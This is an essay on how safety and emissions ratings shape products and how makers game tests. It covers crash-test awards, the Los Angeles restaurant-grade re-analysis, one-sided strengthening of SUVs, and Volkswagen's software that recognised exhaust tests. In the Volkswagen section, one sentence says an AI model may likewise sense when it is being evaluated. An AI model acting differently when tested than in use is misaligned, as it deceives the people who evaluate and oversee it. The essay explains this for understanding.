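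The simulation probably overstates the effect of a finer score. It assumes that buyers would use a precise number as readily as they use stars and badges, and Liu and colleagues deliberately set aside the possibility that a simple badge attracts more attention. The simulated 7.4 percent fall is also much larger than the half a percent that the Texas figures imply for the award's whole effect on buyers, though the two calculations concern different changes in information.

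Even a well-designed rating doesn't help a buyer who never sees it. US law has required carmakers to show NHTSA's ratings on the window sticker of each new car that has been rated. *Vehicle Safety Labelling Schemes for Consumers*, by Paine, Paine and Truong, recommends compulsory labels elsewhere too. Many programmes rely on buyers to visit a website, and dealers have little reason to mention a low score. A voluntary label has the same weakness, because makers of the worst cars can opt out. Truong works for Global NCAP, which promotes crash ratings, and the paper's evidence on buyers comes mainly from labels for appliances, fuel and food.

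Restaurants provide a more direct test of whether visibility matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, examined what happened when the review site began to show the city's hygiene scores. Purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12 percent relative to the others. A prominent alert on the low scorers' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that had received an alert were less likely to receive a second one. People reacted to bad scores when Yelp displayed them, so the Patriot's steady sales don't prove that buyers ignore bad results.

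### When a safer choice endangers other people

Buyers who respond to ratings mostly protect themselves, and their choices may harm others. In the Texas collisions, Duong and Scott found that each extra 1,000 pounds in the other vehicle raised the risk of a death in a car by 0.034 percentage points, or 31 percent of the average risk. They relied on the other vehicle's weight because people choose their own car but not the one they collide with. Extra weight in one's own car lowered the risk by a similar amount. Each buyer therefore has a reason to choose a heavier car, which leads to what economists call an arms race. If everyone buys a heavier car, the advantage disappears, but the cars still use more fuel and wear out the roads faster.

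Frontal crash ratings do not encourage it, because they leave weight out. This makes the ratings less informative for the individual buyer, and Duong and Scott asked what would happen if the agencies corrected it. They constructed an adjusted rating:

adjusted rating = award + (γ / δ) × (car's weight − average weight)

Here weights are in thousands of pounds, γ is the reduction in risk to a car's occupants from an extra 1,000 pounds (0.034 percentage points), and δ is the reduction that goes with an award (0.018 percentage points). The first reduction is about twice the second. One award raises sales by 11 percent, so under the adjusted rating an extra 1,000 pounds would raise demand for a car by about 20 percent.

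As other people's cars became heavier, extra weight would become more valuable, so more buyers would want it. Duong and Scott estimate that for every 100 pounds added to the average car on the road, buyers would choose cars about 7 pounds heavier. New cars would stay heavier than the older ones around them, and the people in the older cars would bear the additional risk. The estimated cost to them is about $213 million a year, or about 20 deaths at the $10.7 million per life that Duong and Scott use.

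Those numbers are very uncertain. The margin of error on the feedback includes zero, and the calculation assumes that makers would keep supplying heavier cars and that buyers would treat the adjusted score as they treat an award. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size. If the direction is right, leaving weight out of the ratings is better for road users as a whole, even though it can mislead a family that trades a heavy four-star car for a light five-star one.

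### The Los Angeles restaurant grades

For years the standard example of a published grade that improved health was the hygiene grade for Los Angeles restaurants. In November 1997 a local television station used hidden cameras to show filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants display their inspection results in the window as a letter grade, and the rule took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had visited restaurants for many years, but customers had not seen the results posted there.

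Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that restaurants' inspection scores rose by about 5 percent after hygiene grade cards were introduced. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not depend on its hygiene score, but afterwards an A brought in about 5 percent more than a B. Higher scores might only have meant that inspectors had become lenient, so Jin and Leslie also examined hospital admissions, which inspectors could not influence. Admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20 percent.

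The finding was influential. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that officials or commentators had cited the finding in 61 percent of the debates identified. Ho and his colleagues had believed it themselves. While planning a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions fluctuate so much that even a 20 percent effect would be hard to detect, so they went back to the Los Angeles data to find out why the effect had been visible there.

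Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California from 1995 to 1999. When Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records back to 1983, they found that southern California had been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, which peaked in about 1994. Investigators traced it mainly to eggs from a single large ranch, and egg producers then introduced testing, vaccination and stricter hygiene. The original study therefore began as the outbreak was subsiding in the south. Much of its comparison group was in northern California, which had never had the outbreak.

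Neighbouring Orange County had no restaurant grades, but its rate of reported salmonella fell by 41 percent in 1998, while the rate in Los Angeles fell by 20 percent. Ho and colleagues then ran the original model on the southern counties outside Los Angeles, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. None had changed its policy, but the model still produced an estimated reduction of 24 to 27 percent, the same as for Los Angeles in their data.

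The model also had a fault of its own. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses as a second comparison, to remove any general change in hospital admissions. The intended calculation was:

effect = (change in food-borne admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere) − (change in other digestive admissions in Los Angeles − change elsewhere)

But their equation used a single trend for both kinds of illness outside Los Angeles. Food-borne admissions there were falling and other digestive admissions were rising, so the equation averaged two opposite changes. The resulting error is clearest when southern California is the comparison group. The changes below are in logarithms, where −0.20 means a fall of about 18 percent.

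| | Original model | With separate trends |
|---|---|---|
| Food-borne, Los Angeles | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Food-borne, rest of southern California | −0.05 | −0.19 |
| Other digestive, Los Angeles | +0.09 | +0.08 |
| Other digestive, rest of southern California | −0.05 | +0.09 |
| Estimated effect of grades (from unrounded figures) | −0.28 | +0.02 |

Ho and colleagues still found a reduction of 14 to 18 percent when they allowed for separate trends but kept comparing Los Angeles with the whole state. When they also counted campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning that the original study had left out, the reduction fell to about 10 percent and was no longer statistically significant.

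In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California, but agreed that the difference from the rest of southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the region. Handan-Nader and Ho found this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (2019). The decline had begun in 1994, four years before the grades were introduced, and was just as steep in counties far from Los Angeles. Inspectors also needed months to visit the county's 20,000 or more restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared gradually, and in Los Angeles first.

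The re-analysis does not rule out that the grades affected health. With southern California as the comparison, the margin of error on the estimate for compulsory grades runs from a fall of about 18 percent to a rise of about 22 percent. Ho and colleagues warned in an earlier working paper that the improved methods could miss even a substantial benefit. Los Angeles had only about 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, so one outbreak can change the total a great deal.

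Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores, so customers may well have preferred restaurants with an A. But Jin and Leslie needed the hospital figures to show that kitchens had become cleaner. Without them, nobody can rule out that inspectors gave higher scores once a grade was at stake.

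## How car makers redesign after a test is introduced

Crash-test scores are harder to inflate than restaurant grades, because instruments measure the forces on the dummy and the damage to the car. When a model's score rises, its maker has usually changed the car, though not necessarily because of the test.

### The first years of NCAP

American cars did much better in NHTSA's frontal test within a few years of the first published results. Kahane compared three groups of model years. A poor score is again a weighted composite above 0.6.

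| | 1979–82 | 1983–86 | 1987–91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars with a poor composite score | 49% | 14% | 9% |
| Average Head Injury Criterion | 1,052 | 915 | 827 |
| Average chest deceleration (g) | 54.9 | 46.8 | 46.5 |
| Fatality risk index (100 = average) | 119 | 95 | 91 |

The risk index compares the number of drivers killed in head-on collisions with the number predicted by a formula based on the car's weight and the driver's age and sex. Because the cars being compared hit each other, general improvements in roads and driving don't affect the result. In 241 collisions between a car from 1979–82 and a newer one, 146 drivers of the older cars died, compared with a predicted 126.6, and 132 drivers of the newer cars died, compared with a predicted 147.1. After adjusting for the factors in the formula, the risk of death was therefore 22 percent lower in the newer cars than in the older ones.

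Most of the improvement came with the 1983 to 1986 models, and the later fall in the index from 95 to 91 was not statistically significant. Makers need several years to redesign a car, so this timing fits a response to NCAP, but it fits any other change in car design in the early 1980s equally well. Kahane warned that his study did not address how much of the reduction NCAP caused.

His figures do allow a rough check of how much the better scores could explain. If a good composite score means 26 percent less risk, and the share of poor cars falls from 49 to 9 percent while nothing else changes, average risk falls by

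1 − (0.09 + 0.91 × 0.74) / (0.49 + 0.51 × 0.74) = 12 percent

The move out of the poor group accounts for about half of the 24 percent fall in the index. The rest probably came from improvements within each group or from changes that the score doesn't capture.

### The small-overlap test

The best before-and-after evidence comes from the small-overlap test that IIHS introduced in 2012, in which only a front corner of the car hits the barrier. According to IIHS, about 10 percent of the first vehicles it tested were rated good, and 40 percent were rated poor. By 2023 virtually every vehicle it tested was rated good.

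Most cars did badly because the barrier in a small-overlap crash often misses their main front structure, the two rails behind the bumper that absorb much of the energy of an ordinary frontal crash. The force instead goes into the front wheel, the suspension and the wall in front of the driver's feet, and pushes them into the cabin. The steering column often moves to the right as well and takes the airbag with it, so the dummy's head slides off the airbag's left side, according to PropertyCasualty360's *3 ways cars are getting safer* (2015).

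Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014), in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance*, identified three ways in which makers had responded:

- They reinforced the cabin so that it kept its shape.
- They added structures in the fenders, outside the main rails, to absorb energy.
- They added structures that catch the barrier and push the car sideways, so that it glances off.

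The study compared eight models before and after their redesigns. After the redesigns, the barrier pushed the structure 6 to 45 centimetres less far into the cabin, and the models with the most modifications improved the most. But the changes created new problems for belts and airbags. A car that glances off the barrier loses less speed, but the dummy moves further towards the door. A car with a heavily reinforced cabin stops more abruptly. In three cases the maker had not adapted the belts and airbags well enough, and the measured risk of injury rose even though the structure had improved.

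The redesigns also added weight, though Mueller and colleagues call the increase modest. Porsche engineers said they had added 110 pounds to the Cayenne specifically for this test, according to Jalopnik's *The Toughest Car Crash Test Just Got Even Tougher*. By Duong and Scott's Texas estimates, that much extra weight would make a death in a car that the Cayenne hits about 3 percent more likely.

By June 2016, 13 makers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of these then earned a good rating, according to IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016). Several details suggest that the test caused these changes. IIHS was the only organisation running it, so no law or rival rating required the same design. Many makers didn't wait for the next full redesign. *Driver, Passenger May Not Get Same Crash Protection*, an article on Cars.com, lists the Honda CR-V, Toyota Camry and three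 other models that were structurally changed and scored better within the same generation. And some makers strengthened only the driver's side, the side IIHS tested.

The published ratings may understate how bad the early designs were. The Chevrolet Equinox and GMC Terrain were tested only after structural changes, so the totals leave out their earlier, weaker versions.

### Ratings, mandates and voluntary commitments

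A better design protects people only once they are driving it. IIHS's *Automakers accelerate push to make vehicles safer* (2019) summarises research by the Highway Loss Data Institute, an IIHS affiliate, on how quickly improvements spread. The share of tested vehicles with a good rating rose by an average of 2 percentage points a year in the moderate-overlap test, the oldest IIHS crash test, and by 6 points a year in the small-overlap test.

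Matt Moore of the institute attributed the faster pace to the growing value of ratings in marketing. That is plausible, since awards seem to raise sales, but the comparison may exaggerate the change. If the average for the older test covers all the years it was in use, it includes many years when most models already had a good rating and the share with one could hardly rise.

Improvements spread much more slowly among all the cars on the road, because people keep their old ones:

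| Improvement | Main outside pressure | Share of registered US vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Good moderate-overlap rating | Rating since 1995 | 64% after 23 years |
| Good small-overlap rating | Rating since 2012 | 14% after 6 years |
| Rear camera | Federal mandate | Over 50% by 2023 (forecast) |
| Automatic front braking | Makers' voluntary commitment | About 5% in 2018, 24% by 2023 (forecast) |
| Headlights that turn with the steering | No mandate or commitment | 10% by 2023 (forecast) |

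Rear cameras spread faster after the mandate was announced, and automatic braking spread faster after the commitment was announced. This doesn't show that mandates and commitments work better than ratings, because rating programs also covered both features. NHTSA added rear visibility systems to NCAP in 2013, and IIHS began rating front crash prevention that year.

NHTSA and IIHS emphasise different causes for the spread of automatic braking. NHTSA argues in its *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP) Notice* (2025) that the checkmarks it gives to cars on its website encouraged makers to improve. The share of vehicles with a system that met its criteria for one form of automatic braking rose from under 5 percent in 2017 to over 80 percent by model year 2023. For forward collision warning, the share rose from about 6 percent in 2011 to 92 percent in 2023. IIHS, in a history of its ratings (2025),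 instead credits a voluntary agreement that it helped to broker. Neither organisation has a group of makers that faced only one of these pressures, so the figures cannot show which mattered more.

A mandate can also follow a rating. IIHS began rating roof strength in 2009, and between 2013 and 2017 the government phased in a standard similar to what IIHS required for a good rating. By then makers had shown they could build such roofs. The standard applied to every maker, including any that had ignored the rating.

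Car makers must be able to meet a mandate, because a car that fails it cannot be sold. In May 2024 NHTSA decided to require automatic braking, including for pedestrians, on new light vehicles from September 2029. In November 2026 it proposed giving large manufacturers until September 2031. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems performed poorly at high speeds and in low light, while safety advocates called the delay unnecessary. According to Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected*, the agency feared that makers would be unable to certify some vehicles. A rating programme, by contrast, can set a standard that most cars fail, because those cars stay on sale.

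### Cars with less protection in Latin America

Makers sometimes sell a model with less safety equipment in one country than in another. The Citroën Basalt has six airbags as standard in India but only four in Latin America, where it lacks the curtain airbags that protect heads in a side impact. La Nación's *Un SUV que se vende en la Argentina sacó cero estrellas* (2025) reported that Latin NCAP, the crash-rating programme for Latin America and the Caribbean, gave the Latin American version zero stars in October 2025. The Indian version shows that the maker already knew how to fit the missing equipment, but this isn't a clean comparison between a market with testing and one without, since India has crash ratings too.

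Latin NCAP tests the least equipped version of each model, so a maker can't earn stars with airbags that only the expensive version has. In the 2025 results that La Nación listed, five models from Volkswagen, Nissan, Kia and Hyundai earned five stars under this rule, while the Peugeot 2008 got one and the Citroën Basalt none.

Peugeot and Citroën both belong to Stellantis, whose cars have continued to do badly. The Citroën C3 Aircross had already received zero stars in 2024, with two airbags as standard and no side head protection even as an option, according to Automotive World's *Latin NCAP's latest results* (2024). The Fiat Fastback, another Stellantis car, received zero stars in December 2026. Tribuna do Paraná's *Fiat Fastback tira nota zero em segurança no Latin NCAP* (2026) quotes the programme's head, Alejandro Furas, as saying seven recently tested Stellantis models had scored poorly.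 He wants governments to make safety labels compulsory.

Furas also said, in Factor Automotor's *LATIN NCAP califica con cero estrellas al Chery Tiggo 2* (2026), that most makers in the region follow the programme's requirements. He has an interest in saying so, but the split between makers that follow them and makers that don't is consistent with the American sales figures, in which good ratings attracted buyers and a poor one barely hurt the Jeep Patriot's sales. A company that competes mainly on price may find it cheaper to accept a bad rating than to add equipment to every car.

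Ratings can also go out of date when a maker changes its cars. The Toyota Corolla earned five stars from Latin NCAP in 2022. Two years later the programme tested a Corolla sold in Mexico and built in a different factory, and found that its curtain airbags covered a smaller area. The Corolla lost a star, partly because of the airbags and partly because of faulty warning markings.

### When nearly every car passes

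A successful test eventually reaches saturation, when nearly every product passes and the test no longer distinguishes between them. By 2016, no vehicle had scored below "good" in the IIHS moderate-overlap test for more than four years. IIHS introduced the harder small-overlap test because drivers of good-rated cars were still dying in frontal crashes, including small-overlap ones.

IIHS has since retired or replaced most of its early tests. The side test it introduced in 2021 uses 82 percent more crash energy than the old one. In 2022 it added a dummy the size of a small woman to the back seat in the moderate-overlap test, because back-seat protection had not kept up with front-seat protection. It stopped rating roof strength the same year, which leaves the federal standard to prevent makers from building weaker roofs again.

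Makers can respond quickly when a harder test exposes a problem with a particular part. IIHS (2026) gave the Nissan Kicks, redesigned for the 2025 model year, a poor rating in the updated moderate-overlap test. Nissan changed the rear seat belts, and cars built after June 2026 earn a good rating and qualify for an award. Kia replaced the Telluride's headlights, which were rated marginal, with ones rated good during the 2027 model year, according to IIHS's *Two additional models garner Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026).

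Stricter award criteria do not necessarily reduce the number of winners for long. WTKR's *IIHS announces 2026 top safety awards with stricter crash requirements* (2026) reports that 63 models had won an award by March 2026, up from 48 a year earlier. The rise suggests that many makers had prepared for the new criteria, though some of it could be because IIHS had tested more models by then.

### Revising the tests in Europe and the United States

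Euro NCAP has revised its tests repeatedly. Its 2026 revision is the largest since it introduced an overall rating in 2009, according to Expreso's *Cambian las pruebas NCAP en 2026* (2026). The new rating covers safe driving, crash avoidance, protection in a crash and safety afterwards. Euro NCAP also now assesses driver-assistance systems in real driving, because customers complained about annoying warnings and intrusive interventions, which can lead drivers to switch off even systems that perform well on a test track.

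Latin NCAP raised its requirements in January 2026, and the new rules run until the end of 2029. Its side barrier now hits the car at 60 kilometres an hour, and the programme assesses protection for adults in the back seat. La Nación's *Un SUV que se vende en la Argentina sacó cero estrellas* (2026) reports that the cabin of the Fastback, an SUV that scored zero stars, stayed stable in the frontal crash. The car lost points because the back seat had no side protection for the head and the rear belts lacked devices that tighten them and limit their force. A car can therefore score zero stars in 2026 because of different weaknesses than in earlier years.

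The American programme has changed much more slowly. According to NHTSA, its last major upgrade took effect with model year 2011. Congress ordered further updates in 2021, and the agency finalised them in late 2024, adding tests of pedestrian protection, automatic braking for pedestrians, lane keeping and blind-spot systems. NHTSA planned to start these tests with model year 2026, but in September 2025 it postponed them to model year 2027, after the car makers' trade group asked for at least another year.

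Part of the makers' complaint was reasonable. NHTSA had not yet published its procedures for the pedestrian tests, so makers could not know exactly what to design for. They also said they needed time to redesign models and buy test equipment. NHTSA accepted the delay but rejected the idea that most cars should be able to pass at the start, because NCAP exists to encourage makers to exceed the legal minimum.

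The updated programme is now running, and NHTSA published its first pedestrian results on 18 September 2026 in *Trump's Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*. In those tests, 102 models from 10 makers met the criteria. Fifteen years earlier, Swedish researchers had published a study comparing Euro NCAP's pedestrian scores with real injuries.

NHTSA largely took its pedestrian test methods from Euro NCAP, but it reports only whether a car passes, whereas Euro NCAP gives a comparative rating. The trade group objected that a pass mark gives makers little reason to improve gradually. NHTSA agreed that comparative ratings would be useful, but noted that collision warning and automatic braking had spread while it was giving checkmarks for them. That precedent is of limited help here because few cars met those criteria when NHTSA introduced them, whereas some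 of the 102 models may have passed the pedestrian tests without redesign. Makers that also sell in Europe have faced similar tests there for years.

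## Products that do well in the test and worse in use

Makers can raise a product's test score without improving the product as much in ordinary use. When they design to the test, they improve the product only in the conditions the test measures, a practice that is well documented in crash tests. A few makers, most famously in exhaust tests, have built products that detect a test and change their behaviour while it lasts, in which case users may not benefit at all.

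### Seven SUVs crashed on the other side

IIHS at first ran its small-overlap test only on the driver's side, because every car has a driver but many carry no passenger. In 2016 it took seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings and crashed them at the usual 40 miles per hour, but with the barrier hitting the right front corner instead of the left. Only one would have earned a good rating for protecting the passenger.

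| Model | Passenger-side rating | Structure, compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Virtually identical |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly weaker |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much weaker, though it looked the same |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much weaker, though it looked the same |
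| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin. In the Rogue, the pillar that holds the door hinges tore off completely. The RAV4's door opened, and in a real crash the passenger could be thrown out.

When the engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. IIHS thought the makers of the Forester and the CX-5 had probably used a stronger material, or metal a few millimetres thicker, on only the driver's side, which nobody could have seen without crashing the car.

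Designing to the test doesn't explain every difference in the table. Some asymmetry is normal because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's footwell. IIHS said the small differences in the Tucson and CR-V could be ordinary variation between tests. The Encore lost its good rating because the dummy's head slid between the two front airbags. The evidence for one-sided strengthening therefore comes from four models.

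The makers may not have meant to mislead anyone. *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016) quotes a statement from Toyota that it had improved the driver's side immediately rather than wait until it could re-engineer both sides. IIHS had encouraged makers to do this in the short term. Drivers got better protection sooner, and passengers were probably no worse off than before. But anyone who assumed the good rating covered both front seats was wrong about six of the seven models.

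IIHS also repeated its older moderate-overlap test on the passenger side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did as well as on the driver's side. Becky Mueller, who led the study, pointed out that makers sell many of these models around the world, including in countries where the driver sits on the right and testers crash that side. A maker that wants good scores everywhere has to strengthen both sides. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test, so makers didn't have this reason to strengthen the right side against it. The explanation is convincing, but two cars are a small sample, and the moderate-overlap barrier also hits the main front structure, which cars have on both sides regardless of the tests.

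IIHS introduced a passenger-side test in 2017 and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award for 2018. The test used a dummy in each front seat. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, had found that belts and airbags sometimes restrained the driver poorly when the barrier hit the passenger-side corner.

The first results were much better than those of 2016. According to IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017), none of the 13 cars had a poor or marginal structure, and the main remaining problem was that the airbags in five of them left the passenger's head at risk. The next round tested small SUVs, which allows a closer comparison with the original experiment. FenderBender (2018), a trade magazine, reported that five of seven earned a good rating, while only one of seven would have earned it two years earlier.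 These were not all the same vehicles, and some makers may have been preparing for an angled crash test that the government was considering. Still, such a quick improvement suggests that makers already knew how to protect the passenger but had lacked a reason to do it.

To rate more cars in time for the award, IIHS let makers submit video and data from their own passenger-side tests of models that already had a good driver-side rating. IIHS staff assigned the rating and planned occasional audits. This saves money but removes a safeguard, because the maker rather than the tester chooses which car to crash.

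### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Exhaust tests normally take place indoors. The car stands on rollers while a driver follows a fixed pattern of speeds and instruments measure the exhaust. The main American pattern lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Regulators publish the pattern so that any laboratory can repeat the test, but this also lets a carmaker program a car to recognise the test.

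Volkswagen did so in diesel cars that it sold in the United States from 2008. Contag, Li and colleagues, in *How They Did It*, worked out the method by analysing the software in the engine's computer, together with technical documents that had leaked to car enthusiasts. The software started each trip in test mode if a few conditions held, such as a fuel temperature between −50 and 140 °C, which nearly any start would meet. It then measured the time t since the car had first exceeded a set speed, and the distance d that the car had covered. For each known test, numbered k, it stored a lower and an upper limit on the distance at every moment. The car stayed in test mode only while at least one k had satisfied this condition throughout the trip:

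lowerₖ(t) ≤ d(t) ≤ upperₖ(t)

Once the trip had gone outside the limits of every stored test, the computer switched to road mode and stayed there. Other events, such as a high count of engine revolutions, could also end test mode. The number of stored tests grew from none in the earliest version to seven, and then to ten from 2009. Three of the ten had looser limits, but the computer ruled them out if the steering wheel was turned more than 20 degrees for about a second, since a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

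The software treated every trip as a test until it could rule one out. If it was wrong, the car ran clean for longer than necessary, whereas polluting during an official test would have exposed the scheme. This approach makes it easier to detect tests, because the maker needs only a reliable sign that no test is under way. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors used the air conditioning in its Cadillacs as that sign. Laboratories tested cars with the air conditioning off, so when it was on, the engine could switch to a richer fuel mixture that fixed a stalling problem but pushed carbon monoxide emissions over the limit. Contag and colleagues found that the Fiat 500X used a timer.

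US rules call such a mechanism a defeat device. It requires a product that can sense its surroundings and adjust to them. An engine computer can do this, and an AI model may be able to, which is a problem researchers call evaluation awareness.

Volkswagen gained from road mode because the equipment that reduces nitrogen oxides, the main pollutants at issue, has drawbacks. With one kind of catalyst, the engine has to burn extra fuel every few minutes to clean it. Recirculating exhaust gas produces more soot, which clogs the soot filter. New York's attorney general alleged that Volkswagen's filter would have lasted only 50,000 miles in normal use, while the rules required 120,000.

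### How road tests exposed the cars

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, hired West Virginia University to measure emissions from diesel cars on American roads. The award was about $69,387, according to conference slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The university already had expertise in road testing because six makers of heavy diesel engines had paid it to develop a way of measuring emissions on the road, after reaching agreements with the US government in 1998, according to a report by the university.

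Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments in three cars and drove them on five California routes that included motorways, city streets and a mountain road. California's regulator also tested two of the cars on rollers. The table shows nitrogen oxide emissions as multiples of the legal limit.

| Car | On rollers | On the road |
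|---|---|---|
| A, with a storage catalyst | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B, with urea injection | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C, with urea injection | Not tested | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

Engines normally emit more nitrogen oxides just after a cold start. Only the laboratory test included a cold start, so the comparison, if anything, favored the road results. Car C stayed within the limit on most routes, so the technology of the time could meet the limit.

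On a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State, Car B's emissions averaged six times the limit. But they stayed below the limit on flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres an hour. A road test confined to easy driving could therefore have passed a car that polluted heavily in other conditions.

Thompson and colleagues had found a discrepancy but not its cause, and they warned against generalising from three cars. California's regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) followed up with more tests. In September 2015, about seven years after the cars went on sale, the EPA accused Volkswagen of cheating.

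### The damage to health

Alexander and Schwandt (2022), in *The Impact of Car Pollution on Infant and Child Health*, treated the spread of these cars as a natural experiment, because people did not know that the "clean diesels" were dirty and so could not have avoided them. For each extra cheating car per 1,000 cars in a county, the rate of low birth weight rose by 1.9 percent and infant mortality by 1.7 percent. In an earlier version (2019), they estimated that the 607,781 cheating cars from Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler had caused 38,611 additional low-weight births.

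People in wealthier counties bought more of these cars, so differences between residents might have explained the results. Alexander and Schwandt checked this by looking at petrol versions of the same models, which appealed to similar buyers but were not rigged to cheat the test. A county's share of petrol versions had no effect on pollution or births, which is strong evidence against that explanation.

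The size of the effect is harder to accept. It amounts to one additional low-weight birth for every 16 cars sold, and it implies that pollution does four to eight times as much harm as simple comparisons between places suggest. Alexander and Schwandt attribute most of that difference to errors in measuring pollution, which make other estimates too low. They also checked their figures against exhaust measurements. One cheating Volkswagen emitted as much nitrogen oxide as 44 to 150 petrol cars, so one per 1,000 cars would raise car pollution by 4.3 to 14.9 percent. If cars cause between 5.6 and 40 percent of fine-particle pollution, the expected rise in fine particles is

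0.043 × 0.056 = 0.2 percent to 0.149 × 0.40 = 6 percent

Their measured rise of 2.0 percent falls within this range, but the range is so wide that many other results would have too.

Other researchers estimated deaths by modelling how the extra gas spreads and applying known links between pollution and mortality. Alexander and Schwandt cite three such studies with estimates of 46 to 59 deaths in the United States, including one by Holland and colleagues (2016). *Public Health Impact and Economic Costs of Volkswagen's Lack of Compliance* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) estimates 5 to 50 deaths for each year the cars were in use. These estimates depend on a chain of assumptions, and *Nitrogen-Dioxide Remains a Valid Air Quality Indicator* notes that other researchers strongly criticised the study by Holland and colleagues.

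Oldenkamp (2016) counted 8.5 million of the cars in Europe and 482,000 in the United States. ICCT linked excess nitrogen oxides from diesel vehicles of all makes to about 38,000 early deaths worldwide in 2015, mostly in the European Union, China and India. That total doesn't separate deaths due to illegal software from deaths due to emission controls that simply worked badly outside the laboratory.

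### Official and actual fuel use in Europe

Makers can also widen the gap between laboratory and road without secret software. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, used 24 million fuel purchases by 266,000 Dutch drivers, most of them in company cars. For each purchase they calculated

gap = (fuel use on the road − official fuel use) / official fuel use

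Cars' actual fuel use exceeded the official figure by about 12 percent for the oldest models in the data and by almost 55 percent for models released in 2014. Official fuel use fell from 6.2 litres per 100 kilometres in 2006 to less than 4 in 2014, while actual use fell only from 6.5 litres in 2008 to 5.9 in 2014. Reynaert and Sallee concluded that around 65 percent of the official improvement since 2007 was false.

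European carmakers had used the same laboratory test for advertising and consumer labels for about a decade, and the gap between test and road results had stayed fairly small. It grew after the European Union announced limits on carbon dioxide in 2007 and national governments began to base car taxes on the official figure. Carmakers that left their cars unchanged would have faced an average fine of 1,250 euros per car. Manufacturers may therefore game a test less when its score only informs buyers than when it determines taxes and fines.

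Reynaert and Sallee can't prove that the new rules caused the change, because they had no group of carmakers unaffected by the rules for comparison. They did rule out several other explanations. The gap widened for all ten carmakers they compared, and it still rose by 34 percentage points after they accounted for the model, the date and the car's age.

Much of this was possible because European rules were loose and did not expressly forbid carmakers from submitting modified cars. Carmakers removed optional equipment to save weight, taped over seams, took off the side mirrors and over-inflated the tyres. The laboratories also depended on the carmakers for their income.

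Car buyers may have benefited from the gaming. It kept prices down because it was cheaper for makers than honest compliance, which would have forced them to sell more small or expensive cars. In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, buyers gained more from the lower prices than they lost by choosing cars on false information. The cost, an estimated $1.2 billion a year from 2010 to 2014, fell on everyone affected by climate change. If that is right, buyers have little reason to complain about a misleading test when most of the harm falls on other people.

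### What makes gaming harder

Each countermeasure works against some kinds of gaming and not others.

| Countermeasure | Strengthening one side of a car | Preparing a special test car | Software that detects the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the test conditions | Effective | Little effect | Effective if the maker can't predict them |
| Measuring products in ordinary use | Effective, but only after people are hurt | Effective | Effective |
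| Buying test samples from shops | No effect | Effective | No effect |
| Penalties | No effect, since it is legal | Depends on the rules | Depends on the chance of detection |

Crash-testing the passenger's side is the simplest example of varying the test conditions, and ratings improved within two years. For exhaust tests, European officials considered random speed patterns, according to *An Assessment of Emissions from Light-Duty Vehicles using PEMS and Chassis Dynamometer*. A random pattern would probably have caught the early Volkswagen software, because a trip that matched no stored test would have put the car in road mode while its emissions were being measured. It might not have caught the later versions, because one of their looser profiles matched ten known tests. A car on rollers could therefore have stayed in test mode through many unfamiliar patterns as long as nobody turned the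 steering wheel.

Road tests don't have this weakness. The European Commission was already planning them in 2014, before the scandal. Members of its working group supplied most of the data for ICCT (2014), which examined 15 modern diesel cars over 97 trips. The European Union has since made road tests part of approving new cars. Their effect on pollution is hard to isolate, because makers also faced recalls, prosecutions and falling diesel sales after 2015. The results from Cars B and C suggest that a test route without hills would miss some of the worst emissions.

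If testers had bought ordinary cars, as NHTSA does for its crash ratings, manufacturers could not have submitted cars with taped seams and missing mirrors. This would not have exposed Volkswagen, because the cars it sold had the same software as the cars regulators tested.

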